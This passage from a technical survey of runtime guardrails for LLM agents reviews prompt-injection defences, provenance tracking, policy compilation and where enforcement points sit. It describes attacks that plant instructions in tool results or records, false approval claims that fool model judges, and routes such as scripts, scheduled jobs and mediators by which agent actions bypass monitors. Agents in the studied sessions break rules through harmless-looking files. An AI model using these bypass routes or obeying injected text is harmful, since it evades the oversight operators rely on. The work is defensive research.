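Both systems stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where planted text arrives in tool results and a system can easily mark it as untrusted. They did worse where the attack came through a tool description or built up over a long task. In AgentLAB, for example, the attacker spreads false information over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step. A system may accurately track the source of every value in such an attack, but this doesn't show that the step is unnecessary.

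CaMeL also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 66.3% to 43.1%, while ToolFence reduced it only to 64.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have contributed to this result, and both comparisons come from teams with rival systems. But CaMeL plans from the original request, and many AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way.

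FORGE keeps its records as a graph of messages, tool calls and results. Each event has links to earlier events that may have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a document from a vendor, then a confidential internal file, and then proposes an email to someone outside the company. FORGE can apply this rule to the proposed action *a*:

deny *a* if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

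An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrecy spreads in the same way. The email depends on both documents, so FORGE blocks it. Like Tether, FORGE is cautious. It treats everything in a model's message history as a possible influence on the model's output, so it marks some harmless emails as tainted or secret.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces the policy if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts given to the policy faithfully describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. Whatever supplies those facts must therefore ensure that "HasSecret" has its stated meaning, because the rule depends on it. FORGE can reliably record that an email depends on a particular file but, like Tether, it relies on somebody to label the file correctly.

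Some of FORGE's facts also come from interpretation. In an airline customer service test, FORGE's rules depended partly on the reason a customer gave for cancelling a flight, which software had to extract from the conversation. FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, so the extracted facts were probably accurate enough to be useful. The rate fell for one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

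Good records don't determine the best policy either. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same kind of event graph and GPT-4o as the agent. They also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results. With this protection alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. One policy blocked consequential actions once the agent's context contained untrusted text, which reduced successful attacks to 0.6% but task completion to 33.2%. The other checked where each action and its arguments came from, and it allowed 0.9% of attacks to succeed with 62.5% of tasks completed.

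### Missing and out-of-date evidence

FORGE's policy language treats any fact it can't derive as false. The effect of missing evidence therefore depends on how the policy author phrases the rule, as it did when the email detector crashed. To treat "not known" differently from "no", the policy author needs a separate value for it, like "unknown" in ActGov's fields, and a rule for handling that value. The rule could block the action, request the missing fact or refer the case to a person.

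Evidence can also become outdated between the time the guardrail collects it and the time the action runs. The agency may have removed a hotel from its approved list an hour after the harness copied it. Before each decision, FORGE waits until its policy engine has received all the recorded events that led to the action. This prevents one version of the problem, but it doesn't update a copied list.

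*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits how long a decision stays valid. The system issues a signed permission for each approved action, and a gateway checks the permission, including whether anyone has revoked it, before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. If the facts change ten seconds after approval and nobody revokes the permission, the transfer can still go ahead, but the same approval can't authorise another one the next day. A policy can similarly set a maximum age for each kind of evidence. A staff member's job title might need checking only once a day, while an account balance may need checking just before each payment.

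### Conflicting evidence

If the agency adds a second detector with the same error rates and blocks an email when either one flags it, the result depends on how much their errors overlap. The five violations the first detector misses all still go out if the second misses them too, and none go out if the second catches them all. The number of wrongly blocked emails ranges from 198, if both detectors raise false alarms on the same emails, to 396, if their false alarms never coincide.

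The agency could instead block an email only when both detectors flag it, and have a person review it when they disagree. If the detectors make their errors independently, the guardrail would automatically block about 90 violations and four permitted emails. On average, less than one violation would get through without review. But a person would have to read nearly 400 emails, almost all of them permitted.

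Model judges are probably not independent of one another. In Ray's test, judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels. They may have shared blind spots, or the labels and the judges' instructions may have defined a violation differently. Either way, agreement among similar models is weaker evidence than it first appears.

When the sources differ in quality, the policy can give one priority. If the detector assigns a low score but a search finds the guest's exact passport number in the message, the agency should trust the match. Under "deny-overrides", which FORGE uses, a false alarm from even the weakest source is enough to block an action, so the agency has to decide which sources should be able to block one on their own.

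### Evidence that an attacker writes

The detector's 5% miss rate applies to ordinary emails. It may be far higher when somebody writes a message to get past the detector. Ray added the same short, false claim of approval to all 35 attack instructions, without adapting it to any judge. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. If the miss rate of the agency's detector rose by 20 points, the smallest of these eight increases, 25 of the 100 violations would go out instead of five under the same rule.

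An operator can allow for this only by knowing how much damage an attacker can do. Suppose the operator has calibrated the guardrail on ordinary violations so that the chance of an unsafe run of *H* actions is at most δ. If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each action by up to η, Ray shows that the limit becomes

δ + *H*η

The operator can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter target for each action, δ/*H* − η. For a single action with a limit of 10%, the target is 6% if an attacker can add 4 percentage points. If the attacker can add 20 points, no usable target remains and the method blocks everything. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on η, because a better attack may exist.

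A policy can also restrict what untrusted text can change. TrustJev caps the influence of evidence on the verdict. In ToolFence, a tool's output can supply a value for an argument but can't create a permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system rejects a protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, if its value appears only in untrusted content. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, no attack succeeded against their system in one run each of the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks.

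All of these restrictions depend on knowing which sources to trust. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave that decision to the organisation that deploys the system, and acknowledge that the system can't correct for a wrongly trusted source. Suppose the travel agency marks its booking records as trusted but lets hotels edit their own contact details. An attacker with access to a hotel's account could then enter a new address, and the guardrail would record it as coming from a trusted source.

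Sometimes the only source is untrusted. If an employee asks the assistant to write to a new hotel, the assistant may have to take the address from the hotel's website. The policy could block the email, but then the agency couldn't contact new hotels this way. The policy could instead require the employee to confirm the address, but this helps only if the employee checks it against something the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone number from an earlier invoice.

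## Which policies can be stated apart from the evidence

The travel agency can require an employee to confirm a new hotel's address before the assistant emails the hotel. The harness holds the email until the employee answers, then sends or discards it. But suppose the agency has another rule that lets the assistant pay a hotel at once, provided that a confirmation follows. A check that runs before the payment can't enforce this rule, however good its evidence, because the confirmation hasn't happened yet.

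The form of a policy therefore limits what fixed rules can do with it. Computer scientists had worked out much of the theory behind this before anyone built agents on language models.

### Violations that show in a finite history

A trace is the sequence of actions that a program carries out, which may go on forever. A policy *P* can be treated as the set of traces that comply with it. The policy is a safety property if every violation shows after a finite number of actions:

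if *x* ∉ *P*, then for some *n*, no trace that starts with the first *n* actions of *x* is in *P*

Those first *n* actions are called a bad prefix. "After the user revokes access, send nothing" is a safety property, because once the assistant has sent a message after the revocation, nothing it does later can repair the violation. "A confirmation eventually follows every payment" is not a safety property, because the confirmation could still arrive however long the agency has waited.

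Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to act on the history so far, and if a policy is not a safety property, some trace violates it without ever reaching a point where stopping would be justified. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described edit automata, monitors that can also hold actions back and release them later. These can enforce more policies, including the one about payments.

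Ray adapts this theory to a gate that decides on each tool call before the harness runs it and can't undo the call. The gate may allow the call, block it or substitute another one. It must be sound, meaning that the executed actions never contain a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies. Without this second requirement, a gate that blocks every call would suffice.

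Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish good histories from bad ones. The theorem excludes policies that no trace satisfies. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a few registers for values such as a user's name, and counters, possibly one for each recipient. Ray gives three example policies for an assistant that sends email and money.

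| Policy | What the gate has to remember | What it has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day | Running total for each recipient and day | Recipient, amount and date |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | That a revocation has occurred |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | Nothing | Recipient, and whether the message contains personal data |

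For the spending cap, the gate allows a transfer of amount *v* to recipient *k* on day *w* if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*

where *c* is the cap. With a cap of €500, a hotel that has already received €450 today can receive another €50 but not €80. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that could supply it could start a new day whenever it needed one.

The personal-data rule requires no memory, yet it is the hardest of the three to enforce. Ray's theorem covers it only by assuming an oracle that always correctly reports whether a message contains personal data. A real detector misses some personal data and raises some false alarms.

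Under the oracle assumption, one line of code could enforce any safety property, because the oracle could answer the question "does this action break the policy?" The rule would be formally separate from the evidence, but the oracle would be making the whole decision. A policy is usefully separate only if somebody can establish the facts it depends on without deciding the case. The date and amount of a transfer easily meet this condition, but "contains personal data" meets it less well, because a person or a model has to interpret both the message and the phrase.

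The evidence must also distinguish the cases that the policy treats differently, which the detector's "unclear" label failed to do for the agency's emails. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, but she then edits a required field. If a guard receives only the message "ready", its input is the same before and after the edit, although the guard should accept the first draft and not the second. Recording the time of the last edit would separate the two drafts. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if and only if any two situations that require opposite decisions give it different inputs. In general, finding the smallest set of checks that separates every such pair is NP-complete, so no known method is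 fast in all cases.

### Confirmations that come after the payment

Ray uses the payment rule to show that a gate can't always enforce a policy without interfering with compliant sequences. When the assistant proposes a payment, the required confirmation may or may not follow. The history is the same in both cases, so the gate has to make the same decision. If it blocks the payment or substitutes a different action, it interferes with the sequence in which the confirmation would have come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the policy fails and the gate can't get the money back.

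An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by holding the payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation and then releasing both. If the assistant never proposes the confirmation, the automaton never releases the payment. This works only if the payment can be delayed. It can be if the confirmation is a form that the assistant can file at any time, but not if the hotel has to confirm that it received the money, because the hotel can't do that until the automaton releases the payment. Tether's scratch directory and Kairos's staged effects give those systems some of an edit automaton's power, but only over actions that can be delayed.

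The agency can often replace such a rule with a safety property. It could require the confirmation before the payment, or block any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The second option requires remembering only whether a payment is unconfirmed, and it limits the damage to a single unconfirmed payment. Both policies differ from the original rule, though, so the agency has to decide whether either is acceptable. A 24-hour deadline for the confirmation would help less. It would make a violation detectable in finite time, but a gate could only report the violation, because blocking tool calls can't keep the deadline from passing.

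### Checking a set of rules before it runs

A policy in Ray's form is easy to apply because the gate makes one update for each call. Predicting what the rules will do can be much harder. One basic check is whether any sequence of actions could trigger a denial, because otherwise the prohibition has no effect.

Ray proves that no algorithm can perform this check for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a policy author could write rules that produce a denial exactly when a given program stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Therefore no algorithm can determine, for every such set of rules, whether a denial will occur.

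The check becomes possible if the counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. With a cap of €500, the analysis can treat all totals above €500 as the same, because a total never comes back down. That leaves finitely many totals to consider. The analysis also needs to consider only one recipient, since each recipient's total changes independently of the others. Spending caps, rate limits and revoked permissions all fit these restrictions, and Ray judges that the common rules in Progent do too. The analysis needs a moderate amount of memory, but may take very long in the worst case.

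Ordinary business rules can fall outside these limits. If a refund reduces the day's total, the counter can go down. If the assistant may spend only as much as it has received, the rule compares two counters. The gate can easily enforce both rules, but Ray's guarantee that an analysis will finish no longer applies.

### The proof about perfect output guards

A guard on a model's text has a related limit. In their November 2026 preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long ask when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the language model could produce any finite string, as they assume, such a guard exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

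One direction of the proof is immediate, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect guard. Given any string, we can run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces that string, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. The guard then judges the string correctly, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

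If no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a list of exceptions could correct them all, and the corrected guard would be such an algorithm. So a guard that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy that forbids phrases from a fixed list is decidable, because a program can always check whether a text contains one of them. But no algorithm can decide, for every program a model might write, whether running it would delete a customer database. The program might run a calculation first and delete the database only if the calculation ends, so deciding the policy would require solving the halting problem. A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable.

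As Amer and colleagues acknowledge, these results follow from decades-old theorems, and they depend on the assumption that there are infinitely many possible strings. Deployed models have a maximum output length, so each can produce only finitely many. A perfect guard for a real model therefore exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each string, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Knowing this doesn't help anyone build the guard, because the table would have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries for outputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

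The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for a guard in practice. If a finite set of strings accounts for 99.9% of a model's output in ordinary use, a guard could pass the permitted strings in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. Such a set exists for any accuracy below 100%, though for an undecidable policy no single method can build the guard from every such set.

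A low average error rate may still be little comfort if somebody is attacking the system. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss for each use:

expected loss ≥ ασλ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If 1% of uses are attacks, half of them succeed and each success costs at least €10,000, the expected loss is at least €50 per use, even if the guard almost never errs with ordinary users. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that policies defined by meaning or effect include a tolerable error rate and the kind of use and attacker it applies to.

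Perfect enforcement is sometimes possible at another point in the system. A guard can't determine from the text of every program whether it will delete the database, but a monitor can run the program and stop it when its next action is the deletion. This works if the harmful actions can be listed and the monitor can observe and stop every one. That is an argument for enforcers such as OpenShell and Tether. Monitoring actions doesn't help with the hotel email, because the action is ordinary and the harm is in the text, so the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

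### Turning a policy document into a gate

Most organisations write their policies in prose for people to read. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a gate on tool calls. A program first splits the document into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, using only conditions from a vocabulary of named predicates, such as "the cabin is basic economy". A programmer has already written the code that evaluates each predicate. The vocabulary for the paper's three customer-service domains contains 34 predicates. Because the model's answers vary, the compiler runs this step five times and keeps the rules proposed in a majority of runs. It then checks them against the published descriptions of the tools and writes out the gate, which makes its decisions without a language model.

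For example, under the airline policy, customers can't modify basic economy flights. The compiler turns this into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights for basic economy reservations. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed. When a rule requires the user's confirmation, each confirmation covers one action.

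The checks were necessary. The model derived a rule from a clause about authenticating users at the start of a conversation. The rule blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no user could have authenticated. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. Similar faults affected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer. After merging duplicates and discarding faulty or unpopular candidates, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

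The check for such deadlocks tests each rule separately, so it misses two rules that block each other because each guards the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues found that a file with such a pair loads without an error or warning.

The gates were tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests under a company's written policy. The agent was Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. Violations were counted with separate sets of handwritten rules that covered 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

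| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Retail: tasks completed without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

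With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks, probably because a forbidden change usually makes the task fail anyway. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself.

Yu and colleagues also tried NOMOS on AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy once after it blocked too much legitimate work. In the banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence and never with the gate. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it. When they ran Progent on the same tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference in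 completion between Progent and NOMOS could be chance.

The cases behind these figures show how the source of a policy matters. Progent writes its rules from the user's request, so when a user asked to pay a bill "like last month" without naming an account, its rules couldn't limit the payment to the right one. The compiled banking rule lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before, whatever the request. It therefore stopped every payment to the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the file the user had pointed to. ToolFence can permit such a payment because it sets permissions for each task. In 8 of 288 attacks, an injected instruction diverted money to a known payee, which the banking rule allows. On other AgentDojo tasks, where legitimate work often means acting on names and addresses found along the way,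 the gate reduced ordinary task completion by up to 76 percentage points.

### What goes missing when words become fields

The compiler checks that a rule can work with the tools it guards, but not that its predicate means the same thing as the policy clause. Yu and colleagues found that even the basic economy rule covers more cases than the clause it came from. In a telecom policy, a clause required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule was well formed, and the researchers found the error only when they replayed the rule over recorded conversations, where it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had completed their task.

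Other words have more than one reasonable translation. The customer-service policies require the agent to list the details of an action and obtain the user's explicit confirmation. If a user says yes to three changes at once, the handwritten rules count that as permission for only one. If one yes instead covers every change the agent has announced, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The conversations are the same in both counts, so nearly half of the original figure depends on a choice that the policy's writers may never have considered. With the gate, the rate is 2.6% on either reading. The handwritten rules omit the requirement to list the details because the researchers couldn't find a way for a program to check it.

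A model that reads the policy may interpret it no better than handwritten rules do. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge about 160 changes under the same clauses, and it agreed with the handwritten rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 came from ambiguities like those about confirmation. In another 30, the model was wrong about the facts. For example, it said customers couldn't cancel bookings made 23 hours earlier, although the policy allowed 24 hours. The handwritten rules were wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved. Dates and deadlines work well as fields, and a fixed rule handles them more reliably than this model did.

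A word like "reasonable" has no such field. Suppose the travel agency lets its assistant offer customers a reasonable refund when a trip goes wrong. The agency could replace the word with a limit of €100. The rule would be predictable, and the agency could replay it on old cases, but the rule would refuse €120 to a family stranded overnight and allow €100 for a ten-minute delay. Adding fields, such as the length of the delay and the price of the trip, would bring the rule closer to what the agency meant, but with each one the agency would decide in advance a question it had previously left to whoever handled the case.

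The agency could instead keep the word "reasonable" and have a language model fill in a field called "refund is reasonable". The model would then be deciding the case, even though the policy would look like a fixed rule and the model's "yes" or "no" would be recorded as evidence. This would be little better than asking the model for a verdict directly. A mixed policy keeps more of the benefit: refunds up to €50 go through, refunds above €500 need a manager, and a model or an employee judges the rest. Someone still has to interpret "reasonable", but only for refunds between those two amounts.

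### Who writes the policy

Stating a policy in fields takes skills that most users of agents don't have. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fourteen of the products let someone write a policy, and the survey found that how a product enforces the policy depends largely on who writes it. Developers write configuration files or code, which often go to a deterministic engine. End users write instructions in ordinary language, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file or the rules files of the code editor Cursor. The product adds these instructions to the agent's prompt and relies on the agent's model to follow them. Prompt instructions gave weak protection in Microsoft's test.

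Wang and colleagues list four ways for end users to write policies in these products. Two of them, Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI, reach a deterministic engine, so the paper's conclusion that end users can't get reliable enforcement without becoming developers is a little too pessimistic. In both, the user names commands or tools. A user can reliably block a download command this way, but can't express "don't contact a client until I've read the draft". Claude Code's auto mode falls in between, because a separate model applies the user's prose rules.

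As a remedy, the survey suggests letting users write policies in ordinary language and having software translate them into enforceable rules. But translation loses some of the policy. Wang and colleagues cite a test of AgentSpec, a language for runtime rules, in which a language model produced only 70.96% of the needed rules. NOMOS catches many faulty translations, but a programmer must first supply the predicates for each domain. If nobody has written a predicate for whether a user has read a draft, the compiler can't translate an instruction that depends on it.

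## Whether every action reaches the enforcement point

A rule affects only the actions that reach its enforcement point, even if a compiler like NOMOS has translated the clause correctly and the evidence is accurate. Suppose the travel agency enforces its ban on sending personal data only at the email tool. The website agent has a shell, and a script it runs there could connect directly to the mail provider, so the decision point would never receive a request it would have denied.

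Taking the email tool away from the website agent wouldn't solve the problem. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted the effects available in one coding-agent session into ten classes, such as starting another agent or reading secrets. The shell alone could produce effects in five of these classes, so removing the named tools for those effects still left them possible, although the harness could refuse individual shell commands. For this reason, *Metis* (2026) argues that a gate should report which routes to an effect it checks.

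An enforcer's position also determines what evidence it can use, so a network rule that covers the script's connection still can't filter by the email's recipient.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) set out to measure how much each position covers. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including shell commands and HTTP calls to a tool server (a program that offers tools to agents). They compiled the list from real harnesses, in discussion with two language models, and don't prove that it is complete.

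They then compare eight placements for a control. For each path and placement, they work out from the design whether the control checks the action, the action bypasses the control, or something outside the policy, such as a firewall, prevents the action. In the table, they count only the results that don't depend on the deployment's configuration.

| Placement | Paths checked | What the control can inspect |
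|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway in front of HTTP tool servers | 1 | Content and headers of tool requests |
| The same, with other outgoing connections blocked | 1 (and 1 prevented) | The same |
| Gateway in front of all tool servers, with other connections blocked | 3 (and 1 prevented) | The same |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
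| Harness checks and a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness, such as Progent | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The kernel misses tools that work only in the harness's memory, and it catches scheduled jobs only if they trigger one of its checks when they run. Five paths escape every placement below the kernel because they cross neither a gateway nor the part of the harness that dispatches tool calls: operations that the harness process performs directly, traffic through a local helper program, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive the call that started them, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

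The kernel covers a wide range of actions but provides the least informative evidence. It may record that a process opened a customer file, but not which tool call caused this or what the user had asked for. Its records also include the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine. Most of the deployed systems that Toyoda and colleagues classified enforce policy at points that cover fewer actions, and gateways are the largest group.

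Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gives the controls more to inspect, but coverage stays at five paths. Toyoda and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information without adding coverage. They write that a gateway may check actions on two more paths if the deployment routes them through it, yet they mark both paths as bypassed when the gateway works alongside harness checks. Some deployments should therefore gain coverage on those two. But no combination below the kernel can reach the five other paths, which cross none of its enforcement points.

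### What the controls checked in practice

The guardscope software tests these predictions by replaying a fixed set of actions without a language model. The control under test records each decision, while a separate sensor called Tracee records activity at the kernel level. If Tracee recorded an action and the control has no decision for it, the action bypassed the control. If the control recorded a denial, guardscope checks that Tracee has no record of the action. Before each run, the control must refuse a test action, since a control that hadn't finished starting up would appear to miss everything.

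The workload contains 15 actions, which use only four of the 15 paths. Seven are tool calls. The other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or read credentials. The configuration with harness checks and a gateway from Microsoft's toolkit checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel-level control, checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and blocking one, but none of the tool calls.

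All four paths are among the 13 that a kernel-level control could cover, so according to the design analysis, ActPlane could have checked all 15 actions. It checked seven because a kernel-level control responds only to events for which its developers have installed a hook, and ActPlane had no suitable hook for the tool calls or for one kind of network message.

The two setups together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although no run combined them. Using a kernel-level control with one in the harness can therefore cover more actions, and Toyoda and colleagues recommend using both.

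The runs matched the analysis on the four paths they used, but the results for the other 11 come from the analysis alone. "Checked" means only that an action crossed an enforcement point, so a control could check all 15 paths and still allow every harmful action. For example, the harness counts as checking a shell command when it approves the command line, even if the script it runs does something the harness would have refused.

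### ActPlane

The coding agents that ActPlane controls often receive their rules in ordinary language. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 1,361 rules in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. About 45% concerned commands, file access or network connections, which a kernel-level control can check. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% concerned only matters such as reasoning or style.

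Even the rules that concern actions on the computer are often incomplete. "Run the tests before committing" (saving a set of changes to the project's history) doesn't specify which command runs the tests. The agent can usually work this out from the project's files, but the kernel can't. ActPlane therefore lets an agent write the precise rule, and enforces it with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs in the kernel.

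For the testing rule, ActPlane tracks the latest successful test run and the latest edit to the source code. In simplified form, the rule is

allow commit if *t*_test > *t*_edit

where each *t* is the time of the latest such event. If the agent edits a file after testing, it has to test again. The rule holds whether the agent commits with a direct command or through a script. ActPlane can also label data, as Tether does, and stop a process that has read a secret file from opening an outside connection.

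An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, so ActPlane's security guarantee covers only the rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can later add restrictions for itself and the programs it starts, but it can't remove or weaken the earlier rules.

Zheng and colleagues place the compiler outside the trusted computing base, arguing that its faults can weaken only the agent's own rules. But the compiler also translates the earlier rules, so a fault could weaken those too.

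The ActPlane evaluation used a sample of 38 rules, with five recorded agent work sessions for each. Two of the five sessions complied with the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file that looked harmless. A second agent then continued from each recording, which showed whether it corrected a violation after the control responded. One of the alternatives to ActPlane was FIDES, which tracks how data moves between tool calls.

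| Control | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three controls on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. These controls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost no violations hidden behind harmless-looking files.

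The result depends on the explanations as well as on detection. Without explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent corrected fewer than a third of them, because a bare refusal from the kernel includes no guidance on what to do instead. The explanations may also have contributed to the rise in false alarms from 1 to 18. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that covered too much.

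The same language model was both the agent and the main judge of outcomes, although people reviewed a sample of its judgements. Detection rose to 94.7% when the researchers showed the rule-writing agent its misses and let it revise the rules. The revised rules were tested on the same sessions, so the result shows that most of the misses came from faulty rules the agent could repair, but not that new rules would perform equally well.

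A second test used 361 workplace tasks that required an unsafe action. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, using rules that another model had written from the task descriptions alone. In the 28 it missed, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file, or a change inside another service. For the changes inside services, a suitable rule existed, but the agent achieved the same effect through a path that had no hook.

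ActPlane also accepts a gap that better hooks wouldn't close. A rule that names one program doesn't cover another with the same function, even if the kernel observes every file and connection the second program uses. The enforcer receives the event but doesn't match it to the action the rule forbids.

### Giving the kernel more context

Some designs try to combine the harness's knowledge with the kernel's wider coverage. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes one that judges a tool call using the agent's identity, the source of its inputs and the tool's declared needs. It turns the result into a list of permitted system calls and installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts. A tool that misstates its needs can pass the first check but can't make a system call outside its list. The design resembles KNOX, which derives its kernel settings from a plan, and has a similar limit in that it doesn't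 stop a harmful action that uses only the listed calls.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts system calls while the tool runs. If its starting profile doesn't cover a request, a language model decides whether the request is necessary and safe, given the task and the current tool call. AgentBouncer blocks only the offending operation, so the rest of the command can finish. It stores each decision for the rest of the run, and the model can extend an approval from one file to everything in a folder that contains it. This reduces repeated calls to the model, but one mistaken approval could expose the whole folder.

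Kairos places its monitor on the host, where the isolation layer leaves the agent no other channel, so its coverage doesn't depend on which tool or interface the agent uses. But *Kairos* acknowledges that whether an action should be allowed often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. The monitor can therefore receive every effect and still let an attack through or block legitimate work.

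### When a mediator opens another route

A kernel or sandbox that covers a path may also block work that the user needs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that has to upload a status report to an approved service, but its sandbox has no network access. A mediator outside the sandbox makes the upload possible by sending requests that a separate guard has approved.

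The attacks plant instructions in material the agent reads. Some try to change protected files, and others ask the agent to send out an artificial secret, in some cases to the approved service itself. The researchers ran each task twice under each of five combinations of controls. The first set had seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones, for 110 runs, and the larger set had 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, for 300 runs. They measured harm by checking the files and the messages that arrived, rather than relying on the controls' own logs.

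| Controls | Harmful attack runs (110-run set) | Ordinary tasks completed (110-run set) | Harmful attack runs (300-run set) | Ordinary tasks completed (300-run set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
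| The same, with a payload check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone allowed no observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The mediator made those tasks possible again, but it also delivered secrets. It sent messages by a separate route that the sandbox didn't govern, so the secrets got out without a sandbox breach. The guard received the full text of each request, but its rule examined only the destination, so it couldn't use the text to detect secrets.

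The sandbox still added some protection. In the larger set, the guard alone allowed four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and mediator stopped the two file changes but not the four disclosures.

The payload check blocked any message that contained a complete line from a registered sensitive file. It stopped both disclosures in the smaller set without blocking an ordinary upload. In the larger set, it missed two messages that contained the secret but not the full line it came from. Both messages came from the same task, so they count as one weakness.

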